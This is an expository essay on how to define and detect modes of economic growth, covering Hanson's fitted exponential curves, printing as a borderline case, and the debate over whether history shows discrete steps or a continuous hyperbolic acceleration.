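# What Counts as a New Mode of Economic Growth

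## What a growth mode is, and why most innovations do not start one

A growth mode is a long period in which the whole economy grows in one characteristic way, usually at one typical rate. Economic historians often divide the human past into three such periods: foraging, farming and industry. The economist Robin Hanson quantified this division in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) by fitting a series of exponential curves to estimates of world product (the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year) going back two million years. He then asked whether a fourth period might follow. The usual candidate for starting one is machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do most of the mental work people now do.

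To answer that question, we first need to know what would make a change count as the start of a new era, which is not obvious. Most people would call electricity, antibiotics and the computer large changes within the industrial era.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time is the same at any size. At a steady growth rate g, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by g. The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund figures in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, an economy would double about every 20 years (0.693 / 0.035). At the 3.1% that the Fund forecasts for 2026, doubling would take about 22 years.

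For the distant past, we can instead calculate growth rates from population sizes. In the IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson describes a population growing from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million modern humans over roughly two million years. That is a 400-fold increase, or a little under nine doublings. If growth was steady, the population doubled about every 230,000 years.

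Hanson's Overcoming Bias blog post *The Growth Groove Game* gives the whole sequence in round numbers. The last two columns below are calculated from his doubling times using the formula above.

| Mode | Began | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | 0.0003% | 0.02% |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years | 0.07% | 5% |
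| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 4.6% | about 25-fold |

The foraging and farming rows use population as a proxy for output. Hanson reasons that people lived close to subsistence for most of history, so a new ability to produce mostly led to more people. The 15-year doubling time for industry fits the second half of the twentieth century better than the present. At the growth rates of 2025 and 2026, the industrial economy doubles in 20 years or a bit more. A mode's "typical rate" is therefore approximate, but this discrepancy is small compared with the more than sixtyfold difference between farming and industry.

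### Why a great invention can leave the growth rate alone

Hanson names fire, writing, computers and plastics as textbook examples of great innovations, but believes that whatever caused farming and industry was far more powerful than any of them. He thinks most innovations happen within a mode and do not change its growth rate.

People invented a great deal while growth stayed slow. Freethink's *Why progress was so slow, for so long* credits the agricultural era with metalworking, the plow, the loom, watermills and windmills, writing, printing, corporations and credit. The economic historian Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, accepts that there was plenty of technological progress before 1750 but finds it too weak to have raised the very low growth rates of the time by much.

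Most innovations do not start a new growth mode, partly because an invention can raise the level of output without changing the rate at which output grows. Suppose a farming economy doubles every thousand years, and someone devises a better mill that makes the whole economy 10% more productive permanently. That is an enormous gain for one device, but it only puts the economy about 140 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and output still doubles every thousand years.

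Growth at a constant rate also needs a constant supply of inventions. Hanson says that within each era, innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. He thinks these two effects have roughly cancelled within each mode. If so, writing and the watermill helped keep the farming economy growing at its usual pace, and it might have slowed without them.

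Most innovations also affect too small a part of the economy to start a new growth mode. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a huge improvement in one of them improves the tractor only a little. Hanson applies the same reasoning to the economy. He argues that even radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing capital very cheap, and that capital accounted for less than a tenth of US output when he wrote. Some sectors grow much faster than the economy around them, but Hanson observes that they almost always slow down once the size of the total economy begins to limit them. Very rarely, a fast-growing sector changes the economy so much that total growth speeds up to match it.

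The evidence for this varies by invention. It is fairly good for computers. Angus Maddison's estimates of world product, which Hanson cites, show relatively steady growth from 1950 to 2003, with no acceleration that lines up with any particular technology. There is hardly any evidence for fire. Hanson's long series has 54 data points, with just two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, too few to show whether growth changed when people adopted fire. The claim that it did not change rests on an assumption that growth among foragers was steady, and Hanson acknowledges this by calling the older transitions more speculative.

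### Definition, evidence and cause

People who argue about growth modes are often answering different questions. One is how to define a mode, which determines what would qualify as a new one. Another is how to tell that a mode has begun, which requires deciding which data series to look at and how large and lasting a change in its trend must be. A third is what caused the mode.

Recent work on England shows how far apart the second and third can be. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses records of wages and population from 1250 to 1870 to estimate when productivity growth started. When plague cut the population, labour became scarce and wages rose; when the population recovered, wages fell again. By 1630 population and wages were both back to almost the same levels as in 1300, which could not have happened if workers had become more productive in between.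 After that, wages were higher than the old relationship implied for a population of that size. The paper estimates productivity growth of zero before 1600, 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

None of this identifies a cause, but it does narrow the possibilities. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some scholars credit with starting modern growth through better institutions, came almost a century too late to have done so. The Reformation, the decline of feudalism, wider trade and movable type printing all remain possible causes. In an essay on the paper, Steinsson recommends finding out when growth began to guide the search for why it began.

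Researchers can also be confident in the evidence for a break in growth without knowing its cause. Clark (2014), in *The Industrial Revolution*, dates the break in England to within about fifty years of 1800, when productivity growth rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, but says the event has "defied simple economic explanations". Bouscasse's team puts the start about two centuries earlier, around 1600. This is only partly a dispute over data, because a slow start at 1600 and a faster phase after 1800 could both be real. Better wage records would not settle which of them began the industrial mode, because that depends on how the term is defined.

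Hanson speculates about what caused each growth mode, requiring only that an explanation fit the dates. Writing, for example, is a poor explanation for farming because the earliest known writing is much more recent. It is also much older than industry, so anyone who credits it with the Industrial Revolution has to explain why it did little for growth before 1800 and a great deal afterwards. Hanson tentatively guesses that foragers grew by passing on behaviour through culture, that domesticated plants and animals carried farming's innovations in their bodies, and that networks of experts drove industry. Even if all three guesses are wrong, he would still count three modes, because he identifies them by their growth rates. If a writer defines modes by their mechanism instead, a mistake about the cause leads to a mistake about how many modes there have been.

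### Four criteria and the case of printing

Four possible criteria for a new growth mode come up repeatedly. The most common is a step change in doubling time, in which the economy moves from one steady growth rate to a much higher one in less time than it previously took to double. The second is a new way of producing innovations, which Hanson calls a meta-innovation. The third is a new way of spreading innovations to more people and places. The fourth is a new feedback loop, in which output increases the people, capital or knowledge used to produce more output.

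Farming and industry plausibly meet all four criteria, so the choice among the criteria can seem unimportant. Printing with movable type is harder to classify. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 printers were working in more than 200 European cities.

Printing was plainly a new way of spreading knowledge. The price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500 (Dittmar 2011, *Information Technology and Economic Change*). Presses printed hundreds of manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest and exchange rates, and the first published description of double-entry bookkeeping appeared in 1494. But industrial techniques still travelled mainly with skilled workers, and printers kept the method of casting type largely to themselves until a description came out in 1540.

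Printing brought something like a step change in the growth of book production, but no one has detected one in the wider economy. Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, estimated the output of manuscripts and printed books in Western Europe over more than a thousand years. Using their figures, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calculates that the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the press arrived, though the manuscript estimates are shaky and the size of the change is uncertain. Economists have found no sign of printing in aggregate productivity or income per head, and estimates for England show no productivity growth for a century and a half after printing began in Mainz.

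Dittmar found that printing had a large effect at the level of cities. Cities that had a press before 1500 grew 60% faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities, and they had not been growing faster beforehand. Printers might have picked promising places, so he checked the result using distance from Mainz as a stand-in for early adoption, and also found the effect that way. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, and distance from the city had no bearing on growth before printing.

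The printing press still falls short of a new growth mode, for two reasons. Cities of the time grew by drawing in migrants, because more people died in them than were born there, so a printing city could grow at the expense of the countryside. The advantage also grew more slowly over time. In Dittmar's regressions, an early press is associated with a population about 21% larger than expected by 1600, 30% larger by 1700 and 35% larger by 1800. Most of the gain came in the first century, which looks much more like a rise in level than a lasting rise in the growth rate.

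Printing also had a feedback loop. Buringh and Van Zanden, whom AI Impacts quotes, describe how cheaper books made it more worthwhile to learn to read, more readers bought more books, and larger print runs then lowered prices again. But this loop ran through the book trade and did not, at least directly, turn the output of the whole economy into more of the inputs that the whole economy used. Printing therefore passes this test if any self-reinforcing circle counts as a feedback loop, but not if the loop must be as wide as the economy.

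The most open of the four questions is whether printing changed how people produced innovations. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, on whose work Dittmar draws, argued that printing made new combinations of ideas possible, and that printers' workshops brought scholars together with craftsmen and mechanics for the first time in a commercial setting. Hanson accepts that printing probably helped industry develop but doubts that anyone has shown it was necessary.

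Printing may have helped cause a later growth mode without starting one itself. Its effects may well have taken time, which would explain the missing growth. Dittmar notes that economists could not find the productivity gains from computers until the mid-1990s either, and movable type is one possible cause of the English upturn of 1600.

### What depends on the definition

The number of past growth modes depends on the definition. Hanson says that the next great transition would be at least the third and perhaps the fifth, "depending on how you count". The lower count includes only farming and industry, while the higher adds the emergence of animal life, after which brains grew, and of the first protohumans. Neither of these additions began as a change in an economy. A definition that required only a new way of spreading knowledge would also include language, writing, printing and probably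 the telegraph.

The count affects what we can infer about the future. Hanson's best-known inference, published in IEEE Spectrum, is that another transition of the same kind would speed up growth between 60-fold and 250-fold, as past ones did. That would shorten a doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own range is a week to a month, apparently because he starts from the shorter doubling time that his fitted model gives for industry. The inference works only if the new change resembles the old ones in the respect that matters. If machine intelligence qualified merely by spreading knowledge in a new way, it would belong with printing, and the precedent would give no reason to expect faster growth in the world economy.

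Economic history may also not divide into distinct modes at all. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky compares the idea of distinct modes with that of a single long acceleration, in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. He leans towards the single acceleration, without much confidence, and thinks a future explosion of growth is plausible on either view. A forecaster who sees one continuous process can extend the curve, but one who sees separate modes has to assume that the next will resemble its predecessors in timing and speed, and Karnofsky sees no very strong reason why it should.

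## Defining a mode by a step change in doubling time

A step change in doubling time is the simplest of the four criteria to apply because it requires only the record of growth. Hanson's paper on exponential modes is the main attempt to define modes purely statistically. He announced the idea in June 1998, finished a first version of the paper that September and revised it several times in 2000, so its numbers differ between versions.

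### A sum of four exponentials

In the version of 3 May 2000, Hanson first fits his 54 data points with a sum of four exponential curves. Each curve has its own starting size and doubling time, so the fit has eight adjustable parameters. A slow curve that starts large makes up nearly all of the total at first, while a fast curve that starts tiny has no visible effect for a long time before it overtakes the rest. Hanson dates the start of a mode to when its curve becomes the largest.

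He picks the curves that minimise the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so a 10% miss counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1950. The best fit has doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 860-year curve takes over around 4700 BC, the 58-year curve in 1730 and the 15-year curve in 1903. The average error is 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, a single curve that grows ever faster and reaches infinity at a finite date.

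The comparison is a little unfair to the hyperbola, which has only about three adjustable numbers. Judging models by their errors in this way is also a problem because, as the economist David Roodman points out in a comment on the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, if a model is just a curve plus an unspecified error, "every model then fits". Comparing two curves properly requires an account of how large the errors should be and whether one error makes the next more likely. Hanson doesn't give one, and he notes that his main errors come in waves of roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so they don't look independent.

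A sum of exponentials also has an odd implication if we take it literally. As Roodman (2020) observes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the growth processes behind every later revolution would already have been at work among our ape-like ancestors, only too small to notice. A curve that doubles every 15 years doubles a hundred times in 1,500 years, so the industrial curve would have been about 10^30 times smaller in AD 403 than in 1903. Its value then would have been far less than a billionth of one person's subsistence. The sum may describe the total well, but its terms can't describe how each growth process developed.

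### Three exponentials and a gradual switch

Adding curves together also leaves no freedom over how abrupt each transition is. Hanson's second model therefore replaces the plain sum with a CES combination (constant elasticity of substitution), a formula that economists use to describe how easily one thing replaces another:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

x is the old mode's curve, y is the new mode's curve, and a sets how gradual the switch is. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. If a is very large, C is whichever of x and y is larger, so the economy changes modes instantly. As a falls towards zero, the switch grows longer without limit. Hanson reads values above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaces the old one, and values below 1 as a sign that the two help each other. To combine three curves, he joins the first two and then joins the result to the third.

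With three curves, this model gives doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. The value of a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. The average error is 1.7%. Hanson prefers this model, which again has eight adjustable numbers and has a total squared error 8.5% smaller than that of the four-curve sum.

The formula also tells us how long each transition took. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. The weight on the new mode is

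s = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

so the ratio of the new weight to the old one, s/(1 − s), equals (y/x)^a. That ratio grows exponentially, at a rate of a times the difference between the two growth rates. When the new mode's weight goes from 10% to 90%, the ratio goes from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold rise. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the transition takes

4.39 / (a × difference in growth rates)

For the transition to farming, the growth rates are 0.693/909 and 0.693/224,000 a year, a difference of about 0.00076. The value of a is 2.4, and dividing 4.39 by the product of a and this difference gives a transition time of about 2,400 years. For industry, the difference between 0.693/6.3 and 0.693/909 is about 0.109 and a is 0.094, so the transition takes about 430 years. With a fitted midpoint of 2020, it would run from roughly 1806 to 2234.

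If a were 1, as in a plain sum, the same change from a 909-year to a 6.3-year doubling time would take only 40 years. Actual growth sped up much more slowly, so a sum of just three exponentials fits visibly much worse, as Hanson found.

### Testing the definition on its own results

The 58-year curve is the clearest difficulty. It is the largest of the four summed curves from 1730 to 1903, but Hanson's table gives it two question marks where the other modes have names. He says it seems to be there just to slow down the transition between farming and industry. Yet it qualifies as a mode by the bare statistical definition, because it has a constant growth rate, grows about 15 times faster than farming, and accounts for a roughly ninefold increase in world product. The curve disappears when the CES formula is used to allow for a gradual switch.

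So the number of modes depends on both the formula and the early data. The 22 March 2000 version of Hanson's paper, whose tables the computer scientist Hal Finney (2000) quoted in a mailing-list discussion, had five curves in the sum and four in the CES combination. By 12 April, Hanson had replaced the prehistoric population estimates with more recent ones, and each model had one fewer curve.

| Doubling time in years | Sum, March 2000 | Sum, May 2000 | CES, March 2000 | CES, May 2000 |
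|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest curve | 515,000 | none | 1,367,000 | none |
| Foraging | about 138,000 | 230,000 | 130,000 | 224,000 |
| Farming | 860 | 860 | 908 | 909 |
| Unnamed | 58 | 58 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 | 15 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

(The March table, as Finney quotes it, gives 13,000 years for foraging in the sum. This must be a misprint, because the ratios in the same table imply about 138,000.) The farming and industry figures hardly changed. Changing the account of the first two million years, where the data are thinnest, was enough to remove a whole mode.

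Finney also found it strange that industry would start to dominate only in 2019, the date in the March version. He asked whether agriculture could still be producing more than industry. He also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years, noting that the Dow Jones index had taken about 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century. Hanson replied that growth halfway through a transition is only half of what it will be at the end, so a 15-year doubling time over the previous half-century was consistent with the model. He promised to look into the question about agriculture.

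The May version acknowledges that "farming" and "industry" can't be the literal sectors, since much of the economy outside farming would have to belong to the old mode. The formula shows why. When x and y are equal, C is 2^(1/a) times either of them. That is twice in a plain sum, where a is 1, but about 1,600 times when a is 0.094. Nearly all of world product then comes from the combination rather than from either curve alone, so it makes little sense to ask which curve is bigger in the actual economy.

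Growth since 2000 has been slower than the fitted curve implies. With the May parameters, world product should have grown about 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019, but Roodman reports that it doubled. The four-curve sum gives about 2.4-fold, which is closer but still too high. By 2026 the CES curve has the world economy growing at almost 6% a year, nearly twice the 3.1% that the International Monetary Fund expects. This doesn't rule out a 6.3-year doubling time in some later century, but growth has so far moved away from it.

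The definition can still help people look for causes. If a new mode grows inside the old economy before it takes over, something should have been growing at the new rate early on. Hanson points to scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. He calls this evidence weak, and it depends on which fitted curve is right. Journals match the curve with a 15-year doubling time, but the 6.3-year curve would require a broader and faster-growing measure of scientific activity. The number of engineers in the United States, for instance, doubled every 10 years.

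### How large and how quick a step must be

Growth rates change all the time, so the definition needs a threshold. In each of the past steps Hanson identifies, growth sped up at least 60-fold. In IEEE Spectrum, he estimates that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry took a few centuries, close to the 2,400 and 430 years calculated above.

A threshold of 60-fold would exclude the 58-year curve, but the only reason to put it there is that it fits the cases Hanson already accepts. Going from 58 years to 15 is nearly a fourfold speed-up, and a fourfold speed-up today would mean growth of about 14% a year. Most economists would surely call that a new era. The forecaster Ege Erdil sets a lower threshold, treating average world growth above 10% a year, if it lasts long enough, as roughly equivalent to a transition. He would not count 6%, because sweeping economic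 reforms or a boom across most poor countries could conceivably produce it.

A step must take less than one previous doubling time, which can still allow a very slow change. The foraging economy took 224,000 years to double, so a change spread over 200,000 years would count as a step. Farming actually arrived in about 1% of the previous doubling time, and industry in nearly half. Under a stricter measure, from 1% to 99% of the new mode's weight, the transition to industry takes 895 years, just under the previous doubling time of 909.

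This matters for one of the few tests anyone has tried on prehistory. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson says his model implies a smooth acceleration from around 100,000 years ago to nearly full farming speed about 5,000 years ago. That would rule out the separate revolution in human behaviour that many archaeologists used to place 50,000 years ago. He cites news of stone-tipped spears made 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites.

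The CES fit of 2000 describes farming as a sharp transition that took a few thousand years. The blog post instead assumes that the farming transition was as gradual as the industrial one. Putting industry's value of a into the formula stretches the farming transition to about 62,000 years. Some version of the model would therefore fit whether archaeologists found a sudden change or a very slow one. Spears and settlements are also only indirect evidence about growth rates.

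A new growth rate must also last, or a postwar boom would qualify. This is easier to confirm when the new mode is fast. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that Finney (2004) forwarded to another mailing list, Hanson imagines world growth of 6% in 2039 and 2040, varying by about half a point from year to year. The rise in 2041 is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Growth then reaches 8% in 2042, which would stand out, followed by 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046, by which time the change would be obvious without statistics. A move to a doubling time of five years would be much harder to recognise, because confirming even two doublings takes a decade.

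### Projecting the next mode

To forecast, Hanson assumes that every transition is drawn from the same distribution, so he treats past speed-ups, and the amount of growth within each past mode, as samples of what might come next. Before there was any economy, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and he counts the change from that pace to the foragers' as another transition.

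In the CES fit, the doubling time halved 7.3 times at the start of foraging, 7.9 times at the start of farming and 7.2 times at the start of industry. Halving the current doubling time of 6.3 years as many times gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-curve sum gives a much wider range, from 0.05 to 4 years, because its 58-year curve splits the arrival of industry into two smaller steps. Whether four years is a reasonable forecast therefore depends on a curve with no historical meaning.

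The projected dates for the end of the industrial mode vary even more. If industry lasts for as many doublings as an earlier mode did, the four-curve sum puts its end in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier mode is used. The CES fit gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, and the first two had already passed when Hanson published them. Counting doublings only from the time a mode dominates moves the CES dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120.

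Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time became shorter over the years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he expected a doubling time between one month and four years, perhaps within 50 years. By March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000), he was predicting weeks. In the abstract of the final version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, which his 2004 essay narrowed to between 7 and 16 days. The range shrank because Hanson changed the formula and the prehistoric data, not because a new transition had taken place.

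Hanson checked the models by refitting them to data from before 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The four-curve sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's final doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concludes that the models estimate growth rates better than dates.

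The sum's result is impressive for a hundred-year forecast. But industry was already well under way by 1900, so the check shows only that the model can extend a mode that has begun. Testing whether anyone can predict the next mode from the earlier ones would require data that stop before industry began.

We can try this roughly with the CES figures. Suppose a forecaster in 1700 had known only about foraging and farming. Foraging lasted 8.9 doublings, and growth under farming was about 246 times faster. If farming also lasted 8.9 doublings, it would end around AD 3200. If the next step were also 246-fold, the new doubling time would be 3.7 years. The forecaster would have been right to expect an extraordinary speedup, but industry arrived more than a thousand years before that date, and the world economy has doubled every 15 to 20 years since the middle of the twentieth century, which is four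 or five times the predicted doubling time.

### How much two or three cases can support

The range of one to two weeks is narrow because the past speed-ups look so similar, but with so few of them, the similarity could easily be luck. If the number of halvings at each step follows a normal distribution, we can estimate the next step from the two seen in data on world product, which had 7.9 and 7.2 halvings. The 95% prediction interval runs from about zero to 15 halvings, or from no speed-up to one of about 39,000-fold. Adding the step from brains to foragers shrinks the interval to between 48-fold and 650-fold. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from treating the size of animal brains and the size of the economy as the same kind of thing, and Hanson himself says that brain size doesn't translate very directly into world product.

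The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* calls the jump projected for the next transition "a bit hard to swallow." When Finney suggested that ever-faster modes would soon lead to a singularity, Hanson (1999) answered that about four past modes could justify projecting one more, or maybe two, but not dozens. He still considered such curve fitting much more informative than speculation about particular technologies, at least for the near term.

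Erdil asks only how often transitions happen, which is a more modest question. He measures time in doublings of world product and assumes that a mode has the same chance of ending in every doubling. He doesn't know that chance, so he starts from a standard uninformative prior and updates it on the two completed modes, which lasted 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and on the roughly 10 doublings of industry so far. The probability that industry ends within the next n doublings then works out as

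1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + n))^2

where 26.4 is the sum of the three figures. For two more doublings, or about 40 years at recent growth rates, the probability is 14%. For five it is 29%. Erdil summarises the result as a chance of about 10% per doubling, which would put the median seven doublings away. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate, as the formula does, moves the median to about eleven, or more than two centuries.

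Forecasters are meant to start with these odds and then update them on evidence about actual technologies. To raise 14% to 50%, that evidence would have to be about six times as likely if the transition is less than two doublings away as if it is further off. Erdil also tried a distribution with a longer tail, which pushed the next transition further into the future. He thinks this sensitivity is a reason to show both.

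One reader objected that Erdil was picking two changes out of all human history and calling them "phase shifts", a term that suggests they follow a common law. Farming and industry may have been equally important without having anything else in common. If so, they don't form a series that could be used to predict the date of a third change. Erdil accepted that the evidence was scant, but replied that every forecast needs some model, and that expecting present growth to continue indefinitely is also a model.

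That defence works against anyone who rules out a transition. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* takes a similar "ignorance perspective", on which growth has sped up greatly in the past, we don't understand why very well, and 120 years of steady growth can't exclude another increase. But this is only a reason not to set the probability of a transition at zero, which is a much weaker claim than a doubling time of two weeks, or even 14% by the 2060s.

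To say more, a forecaster needs a mechanism. Hanson suggests one in the 2000 paper, that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density. This would explain why transitions come after a similar number of doublings, but the forecast would then depend on that explanation as well as on the statistical definition. Day and Walter, in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, start by modelling how population, technology and social infrastructure interact, and derive from this the chance that an economy switches phases or collapses.

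A mechanism can also count against the extrapolation. When Finney forwarded the 2004 essay, he wondered how Hanson would reconcile it with another of his own essays, which had argued that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer, so a single new technology was unlikely to push it quickly into very fast growth. The 2004 essay suggests an answer: wages take about 70% of world income, so machines that could do almost every human task would remove a limit that earlier machines had left in place. Whether that is right depends on facts about labour and machines that the dates and sizes of past steps can't settle.

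## Steps or continuous acceleration in the historical record

Defining modes by step changes assumes that growth moved in steps. On the rival reading, there are no separate modes to count, because a single process has been speeding up since the start of farming or earlier. The agricultural and industrial revolutions would then be periods when growth ran a little ahead of its long-term trend.

### Growth that depends on size

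A short equation describes this kind of growth:

y′ = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the economy or the population, y′ is the amount it gains per year, and s and B are constants. Dividing by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate is the same at every size, and growth is exponential. If B is positive, the growth rate rises with size, and growth is hyperbolic. For example, when B is 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate.

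In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed proportion, so the growing quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes 100 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years.

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to two thousand years of world population. As Roodman recounts, they reasoned that people compete for resources but also copy one another's innovations, so growth can speed up as population rises. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The choice of day was evidently a joke. Population kept pace with the curve for a while, and in 1987 the systems scientist Umpleby published a note in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. But the growth rate had already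 peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and it had halved by 2020.

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the equation an economic basis. In his model, output depends on technology A and population p:

Y = A·p^α

The amount of land is fixed, so each extra person adds less output than the last, which means α is below 1. Population adjusts to keep income per head at subsistence, so it grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

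Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result. Technology therefore grows at a rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two parts together gives

p′/p = g·p / (1 − α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, so B is 1. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, B falls to α, but growth is still hyperbolic.

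Kremer tested whether the population growth rate rises in proportion to population, using a series that runs from 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC to 3 billion in 1960. Population rose about 24,000-fold and its growth rate about 6,800-fold, from 0.0003% to 2% a year, which is not far from proportional. After 1960 the growth rate fell while population kept rising. Kremer accounts for this with a more general version of the model, in which people have fewer children once incomes are high enough.

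He also compared societies that had no technological contact, and found that those that started with more people grew faster in both technology and population. This supports his link between people and ideas. But only a few regions were isolated long enough to compare, and the larger ones also had more plants and animals to domesticate. The comparison also has little bearing on whether growth accelerated smoothly.

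### Adding chance to the equation

Roodman's manuscript, written in 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026, applies the equation to world product and adds randomness. The growth rate is s·y^B, plus a constant that allows for depreciation, plus a random shock at every instant. Because growth depends on size, a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. In one set of 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, one economy exploded by 3000 BC and others still had not by AD 5000.

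For data from 10,000 BC to 2019, his preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In half of the model's possible futures starting from 2019, world product reaches infinity by 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally, because inventions need time to spread and the energy reaching the Earth is limited. In one variant of his model, explosive growth uses up natural resources and the economy collapses. He takes the date when his model reaches infinity as a sign that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. The social scientist Korotayev treats the same kind of date as an inflection point, after which growth gradually slows.

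The estimate of B matters more here than the date. If B is 0.55, each doubling of world product multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Ten doublings multiply it by 2^5.5, or about 45, without any new mechanism.

World product has doubled roughly ten times since the Roman Empire. On the estimates Roodman uses, it was about $79 billion in AD 1 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. It last doubled between 2000 and 2019. At a growth rate 45 times lower, doubling would take about 860 years, which is also the doubling time Hanson's four-curve model gives for farming. A large difference in growth rates between two distant dates is therefore not enough to show that a new mode began between them.

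The two readings do differ about the time before AD 1. World product was about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, and at that size the smooth equation gives a doubling time of roughly 7,000 years. By that equation, the growth rate should have risen more than eightfold by Roman times and kept rising afterward. If farming was a single mode, the growth rate should have stayed about the same from soon after farming took hold until shortly before industry. To tell the two readings apart, we need to know how the growth rate changed within the farming era.

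### The dispute over the farming era

Ben Garfinkel examined this period in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* and found very little support for steady acceleration. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the equation to population data up to 1700, the plausible range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero. B became clearly positive only when he included data up to about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was positive even with data that ended earlier, but mostly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

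Garfinkel also explains why fitting the equation to all of history can't settle the question. An invented series with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards would also give a B well above zero. The estimate mainly shows that growth is faster now than it used to be, which everyone accepts.

Estimates of world product also depend on population estimates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses a series by the economist Brad DeLong and finds that the growth rate rises roughly in line with the size of the economy. But DeLong estimated early incomes from population growth, on the assumption that faster-growing populations were richer, so any error in the population figures carries over into his series. Roodman rejected this method for his own series but still had to rely on the same kind of population estimates.

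Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Garfinkel at length, agreed that the early data are too poor to show acceleration. In Kremer's table, an error in a single figure could make a slowdown look like an acceleration. The table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth sped up from about 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% afterwards. If the AD 1 population was 255 million, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%. A population of 255 million is 50% above Kremer's figure, and one widely used database gives an uncertainty of 75% for AD 1.

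Roodman checked how much errors like this could affect his result by raising or lowering all the early figures together, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This is reassuring about the average acceleration over twelve thousand years, but the check doesn't test the shape of the curve in between, because he moved all the figures in the same direction.

Christiano did not think poor data favoured steps. A model with three exponential curves has more parameters than a hyperbola, so it can fit almost any history better, and any particular version should start with a lower probability. He also thought people take the three-curve model seriously mainly because of a folk belief in revolutions, which rests on the same sort of guesswork Garfinkel criticises.

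Under the Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule of thumb for comparing models, each extra parameter must make the data more likely by a factor of the square root of the number of data points to justify its inclusion. Hanson's models have about five more parameters than the hyperbola, so with his 54 data points they would have to make the data about 21,000 times more likely. Their much smaller average error would easily be enough if the errors were independent. But the errors come in long waves, so the 54 points carry much less information than independent points would, and working out how much less requires a model of the errors.

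Roodman's complaint about unspecified errors applies to nearly all of this literature, including Garfinkel's essay. He also thinks Garfinkel focused on the wrong hypothesis. Some of Garfinkel's evidence counts against a B of 1, but any B above zero still implies that growth accelerates and eventually becomes infinite. Garfinkel accepted both criticisms, though he doubts that better statistics can help much when the data are so bad.

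An explicit error model also makes a hypothesis testable, and Roodman's own partly fails the test. For a series of dates, he fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated what should have come next. In a summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he reports that world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of these forecasts, which he gives a p-value of about 0.1. If the model were right, a miss at least this large in either direction would happen about one time in ten.

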